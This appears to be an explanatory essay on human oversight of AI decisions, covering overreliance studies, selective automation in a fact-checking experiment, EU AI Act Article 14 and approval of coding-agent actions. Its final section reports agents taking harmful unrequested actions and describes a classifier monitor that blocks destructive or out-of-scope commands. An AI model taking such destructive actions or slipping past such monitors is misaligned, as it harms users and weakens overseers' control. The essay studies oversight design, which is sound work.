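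Direct advice helped when it was good, but it made one choice worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive bundle of the online and print editions. Some also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the same price as the bundle. The chatbot correctly explained that the decoy pushes people toward the bundle, then recommended the bundle. The decoy increased choices of the bundle among people who saw the advice, but not among those without AI.

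When BIT removed the chatbot and presented two similar scenarios, no group showed a lasting benefit. The share of people who finished was 94% without AI, 83% with optional advice, 70% with advice in front of them and 65% with the reflective chatbot. This dropout makes the comparisons less reliable, because those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. It also gives a measure of the burden on users. A dispatcher who can't leave in the middle of a shift can still click through the questions without thinking.

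### Different support for different tasks

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared kinds of decision support on two tasks, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. In one task, people solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a pattern. They got 25% right without AI and 54% to 61% with it. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference.

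The results were quite different for logic questions from the law school admission test.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers | Followed right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

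AI-written explanations improved both kinds of reliance, and only this group did better than the AI alone. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, but has to match words to shapes when the explanation describes a visual pattern. The result therefore fits the argument for checkable rationales, although the groups were small and no group answered the logic questions without AI.

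In an earlier experiment with the visual puzzles, participants saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%. An organization that chose a design for this task by asking reviewers how confident they felt would include the explanation, even though it did not improve accuracy.

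### Learning from feedback

Reviewers may need to learn how their decisions turned out before explanations can help them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed the 370 results that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answers.

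Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI team with the better of the human or the AI alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than that baseline (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). Teams given both tended to do better than it (*g* = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. These results make sense if people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

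The evidence is tentative. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. In the experiment by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, participants received feedback after every case and still gained no accuracy from rationales. However, they judged only 20 cases and may have needed more to learn anything useful.

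Feedback is easiest to give in training. Dispatchers could practice on past cases with a known diagnosis and see which kinds of reasons the software had given when it was wrong.

### Whether the extra thought pays

The main objection to these designs is that they make reviewers reject right proposals as well as wrong ones. It follows from the earlier formula for the change in accuracy that a design which lowers overreliance by Δ*o* and raises underreliance by Δ*u* improves two-way decisions only if

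*p* < Δ*o* / (Δ*o* + Δ*u*),

where *p* is the share of proposals that are right. In the house experiment, Δ*o* was 20.6 points and Δ*u* was 6.6, so the break-even point is 20.6 / 27.2 = 76%. Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the software was right about half of them, which favored their design. If the same changes occurred with software that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall by about five points. With three prices to choose from, the real break-even point is lower than 76%, because people who reject a wrong price can still pick another wrong one.

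Defenders can reply that some mistakes do more harm than others. If following a wrong proposal is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises from 76% to about 90%. They can also argue that the trade-off is not inevitable, since AI-written explanations of logic questions improved both kinds of reliance. But the groups were small, and the task was unusually well suited to checking.

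The other drawback is the extra time reviewers need. Even 20 extra seconds on each of 60 calls takes 20 minutes of a shift, during which other callers wait. Miller recommends evaluative AI only where people have time to explore the options, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes it as better suited to experts who make high-stakes decisions without great time pressure. Deciding first also took longer in the alien experiments described in the previous section.

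A two-sided display can still be quick to read. The dispatcher's screen could show "University: 20 minutes, can remove clot. General: 9 minutes, cannot." This gives each hospital's main advantage and disadvantage in ten words, about a third the length of the original rationale. She would still have to judge whether the patient has a clot in a large artery, but she would see at once that the choice depends on it. An ambulance service could test this display against the one-sided rationale on past cases before using it on live calls.

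## Deciding which cases the AI, the person or both should handle

The reviewer sees every proposal in the designs described so far. In *selective automation*, the confidence level determines which proposals she sees. For example, an ambulance service could let the software choose the hospital whenever its confidence is above 95% and send the dispatcher only the remaining cases.

Ruth, the dispatcher, voluntarily did much the same thing as selective automation when she followed the AI's confident proposals and decided the doubtful cases herself. But many reviewers overrule confident proposals too often. Selective automation stops them from doing this, although it also stops them from catching the mistakes among those proposals.

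### When the AI should decide alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, show where to draw the line for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Let *x* be the AI's probability that the statement is true, and assume that it is calibrated. Acting alone, the AI answers "true" if *x* is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). If *x* is 0.1, for instance, it answers "false" and is right 90% of the time. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. To get as many right answers as possible, the AI should decide alone when

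max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*),

and a person should decide otherwise.

Suppose the AI's confidence, *x*, is 0.95 and people who see this number get 88% of the statements right. In 100 such statements, they might correct two of the AI's five mistakes but overturn nine of its 95 right answers. Review lowers accuracy by seven percentage points, so the AI should decide alone. If *x* is 0.55 and people get 64% right, review raises accuracy by nine points, so a person should decide.

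The table shows the results for 60 statements of the first kind and 40 of the second.

| Right answers | 60 statements at 95% | 40 statements at 55% | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| Person decides everything | 52.8 | 25.6 | 78.4 |
| AI decides the first kind, person the second | 57 | 25.6 | 82.6 |

Automating every case and having a person review every case get almost the same number right. Dividing the cases between automation and review gets about four more right than either.

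A reviewer who correctly combined the AI's probability with her own knowledge would do at least as well as the AI on average, because she could always adopt its answer. Automating cases therefore doesn't improve accuracy unless reviewers use the AI's probability badly, and the only other reason to do it is to save time.

### When to show the exact probability

The software also has to show the person some information about each case it sends her. Suppose the AI gives one statement a probability of 50% and another 90%. The software can show each statement's own probability, or show the average, 70%, for both. The average is less informative but still calibrated, because 70% of the statements shown this way are true.

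If people get 62% of cases right when they see an AI confidence of 50%, 69% when they see 70% and 84% when they see 90%, then showing the exact numbers for an equal mix of 50% and 90% cases gives an average accuracy of (62 + 84) / 2 = 73%. Showing the average confidence of 70% for all of them gives 69%. Exact numbers are always at least as good as averages if *V*, people's accuracy as a function of the confidence they see, is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points on its curve never runs below the curve.

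*V* may not be convex if the AI's probability affects how hard people work. Suppose a person checks a statement carefully when she sees 50%, and gets 80% of these statements right. When she sees 30% or 70%, she follows the AI without checking and gets 70% right. If half of the statements are at 30% and half at 70%, the software could show 50% for all of them and raise her accuracy by ten percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's (2022) field experiment with recruiters, whose effort depended so strongly on the AI that they did better with a less precise one.

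Hiding differences can also help when people respond too little to very high probabilities. If people get 80% right when they see 80%, and 84% right when they see either 90% or 100%, showing 90% for both the 80% and the 100% cases is better. But this matters only if the AI can't decide alone, because otherwise it could handle the 100% cases without a person.

The best display also depends on the goal. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, showing only whether the AI leaned towards "true" or "false" was the best way to get people to agree with it as often as possible. Showing the exact probability was better for accuracy.

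### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage of the experiment, held in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of which were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the correct answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calculated its confidence from the token probabilities for "true" and "false", corrected it using the known answers and showed it with every statement.

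People judged 73.5% of the statements correctly and the AI alone would have judged 73.3% correctly, but they did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI. The estimated *V* was approximately convex, so the researchers expected that showing exact probabilities would work best whenever a person decides.

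They used *V* to predict the accuracy of five policies and tested all five on 2,000 new participants in September 2024. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. In the last column, automated statements count as taking no human time.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest and sees exact probabilities | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
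| AI decides confident cases; person decides the rest without them | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| Person decides everything and sees exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three probabilities ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| Person decides everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

The AI's confidence was more useful for choosing who should decide than for informing the person. Showing people this confidence for every statement raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Using it only to select which statements they received raised accuracy to 74.7% and cut their work by two thirds. Once the software had removed the cases where the AI was confident, also showing people the probabilities made no significant difference.

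People still helped, as the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain. Whether that gain justifies 20 seconds of human work per statement depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Under the stoplight policy, people saw 24% whenever the AI's probability was below 40%, 57% when it was between 40% and 68%, and 81% when it was higher. They did about as well as people who saw exact probabilities. This makes sense because *V* was close to a straight line within each range, and where *V* is a straight line, replacing probabilities with their average doesn't change the average *V*. Despite the policy's name, the experiment used numbers, so it doesn't show that colors or words work equally well.

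A developer might try to make people follow the AI by exaggerating its confidence, for instance by showing 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest probabilities.

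### Why people did worse than the AI

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. The researchers estimate that this drop in effort lowered the accuracy of people's own information by only about 0.1 percentage points over all statements, though by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%.

The main problem was that people trusted their own information too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

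The earlier model of anchoring gave an exponent only to the AI's evidence. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated one for people's own information:

odds = (odds from the AI)ᵇ × (odds from their own information)ᶜ,

where *b* and *c* are both 1 for someone who weighs the evidence correctly. The estimates for these participants were *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6. Suppose half of all statements are true, the AI's probability is 70% (odds of about 2.3 to 1 for "true") and a person's own search favors "false" by 2 to 1. Weighed correctly, the evidence gives odds of 2.3 / 2, so she should answer "true". With the estimated weights, the AI's odds shrink to about 2 and her own grow to about 3, so she answers "false".

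Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would raise it by only 0.1. They did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found the opposite in professional radiologists, who weighted their own information about correctly (0.87) but gave the AI far too little weight (0.26). Professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more. If so, evidence of the AI's reliability could help radiologists, while lay fact-checkers need to learn how often they are wrong. But the fact-checkers got feedback after every statement, so a few dozen corrections are apparently not enough to teach them this.

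### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied how to divide cases under the names *learning to defer* and *algorithmic triage*. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases both how to answer and which cases a person would answer better. It can identify those cases using any recorded feature, not only its own confidence. An ambulance service might find, for example, that dispatchers make better decisions than the software whenever a road is closed.

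Agarwal and colleagues criticise this triage approach for treating a person's accuracy on a given case as fixed. In one of their examples, the AI answers "true" to every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing its probabilities. When people had judged all kinds of statements without the AI, they got 61.2% of those remaining statements right, so they would get 61.2% right again if their accuracy were fixed. Agarwal and colleagues instead predict 65.3%, because people who know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed will be more willing to answer "false".

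They did not test this policy, but the argument is plausible. A dispatcher who knows that only doubtful cases reach her will treat them differently from one who sees every case, so a service can't predict how well she will do from her old records alone.

### The effect of a better AI

GPT-4o was already old when Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, to judge 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the *V* they had measured in 2024. The table shows the predicted accuracy.

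| | AI alone | Person decides everything, seeing the AI's probability | Best division | Share of cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the better model, the best policy would still send about one case in seven to a person but would gain less than half a point over full automation. Most of these cases lie near the boundary, where people are only slightly better than the AI. Having a person decide every case would have slightly improved on GPT-4o, but would lose more than three points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

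No participants worked with the new model, so these are predictions. There may also be less room for improvement than it appears, because when the researchers checked 20 statements that GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on, the official answer to 12 of them was wrong or ambiguous.

### Assumptions

The rule for automating a case requires calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues could correct the AI's probabilities because they knew the right answer to almost 42,000 statements. If the AI's confidence later becomes too high, people might do better than the AI on the cases it decides alone, but they no longer see those cases. An organization should therefore have someone judge a random sample of automated cases. Checking 200 cases marked 95% would usually be enough to discover that the AI is right on only 88% of such cases.

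The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which was not quite true in the experiment. People without the AI were more accurate than predicted (68.9% instead of 67.3%), probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people.

Measuring *V* requires knowing the right answers, which are available for most statements about Wikipedia but not for the choice between two hospitals.

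The participants saw a probability but no rationale. If they had also seen a quotation from the relevant Wikipedia article, which is easy to check, working with the AI might have helped them more than the experiment suggests. They were also lay people with no special knowledge of the statements. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that the type of task and the relative ability of person and AI determine whether combining them helps. Tom, the dispatcher, occasionally knew about a closed bridge, but this would barely change his average accuracy at any confidence level. A rule based only on these averages would keep him from using what he knew when the AI was confident. The service could avoid this by letting him take back any case.

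### Reasons to keep a person deciding

Even if review lowers accuracy, it may prevent the worst mistakes. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals with 99% confidence, and ten are wrong. A dispatcher who reviews them all catches six of the ten but overturns 20 correct ones, so the number of mistakes rises from ten to 24. The review is still worthwhile if the mistakes she catches would have been, on average, more than 3.3 times (20 / 6) as harmful as the ones she makes.

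Agarwal and colleagues' method can take this into account, because *V* can measure any observable goal that depends on the same probability. But very rare mistakes are hard to measure. If the software makes a fatal kind of mistake once in 10,000 cases, a test of 5,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing none. An organization that can't rule out such mistakes has a reason to keep a person involved, provided she would notice them.

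Some decisions have no right answer that everyone agrees on. If two patients need the only free ambulance, two dispatchers can accept the same medical facts and still disagree about who should get it. The AI might predict with 95% confidence which patient most people would choose, but that doesn't settle who should go first. It makes sense to send this type of decision to a person, however high the confidence level is.

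People harmed by a decision may also want someone to justify it and answer for it. A named dispatcher can do this only if she had enough time and information to decide differently. If she approves hundreds of proposals a day without reading them, naming her adds little accountability. Someone can also be accountable under selective automation, such as the manager who set the threshold and must check the results. But that manager can explain only why the rule is good in general, and a patient's family may want to know why the decision was right in their case.

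### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as dispatching emergency services. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

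The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

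Organizations that use the systems have duties as well, including, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes, providing competent human oversight.

Apart from the rule on biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. It therefore seems to allow selective automation, as long as people can monitor the system and reverse its decisions. Other laws may still require a human decision in particular cases. Article 14 also does not require the person and the AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone.

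The rule on automation bias may be hard to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness is difficult to enforce legally and that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, since the design of the work and its setting also cause the bias. A dispatcher can be aware of automation bias and still approve proposals unread because four calls are waiting. The rule also warns only against relying on the AI too much. The fact-checkers in the experiment mostly made the opposite mistake, following the AI too little when it was confident, and such a warning could have made them perform worse.

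### Approving the actions of software agents

Programmers who work with software agents, which can edit files and run commands for them, now review AI proposals all day. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked for permission before taking many of these actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

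An approval rate of 97% could mean that users are careless, but it could also mean that most of the commands are safe. To measure overreliance, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

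Anthropic's alternative is a form of selective automation called auto mode. A second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks any it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). People blocked only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943.

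These are a developer's figures about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the result therefore requires knowing how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Cursor's *Auto-review*, which describes a similar system from another maker of programming software, reports that about 7% of chats led to at least one interruption of the user, but this figure does not show how many of those interruptions were necessary.

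Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users have moved away from approving each action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports earlier Anthropic research in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The research also found an approval rate of 93%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to be replacing routine approval with supervision, stepping in when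 something looks wrong.

The contrast between commands and plans suggests that human review is more useful for plans. A user can often see that a plan is wrong because she knows what she wants the program to do, while the agent can only infer it from her instructions. She may know less than the classifier about whether a command is safe. The rejection rates fit this explanation, but they could also differ because a larger share of plans than commands are bad.

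Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage. They will probably do this better if they haven't already had to approve 50 routine commands.
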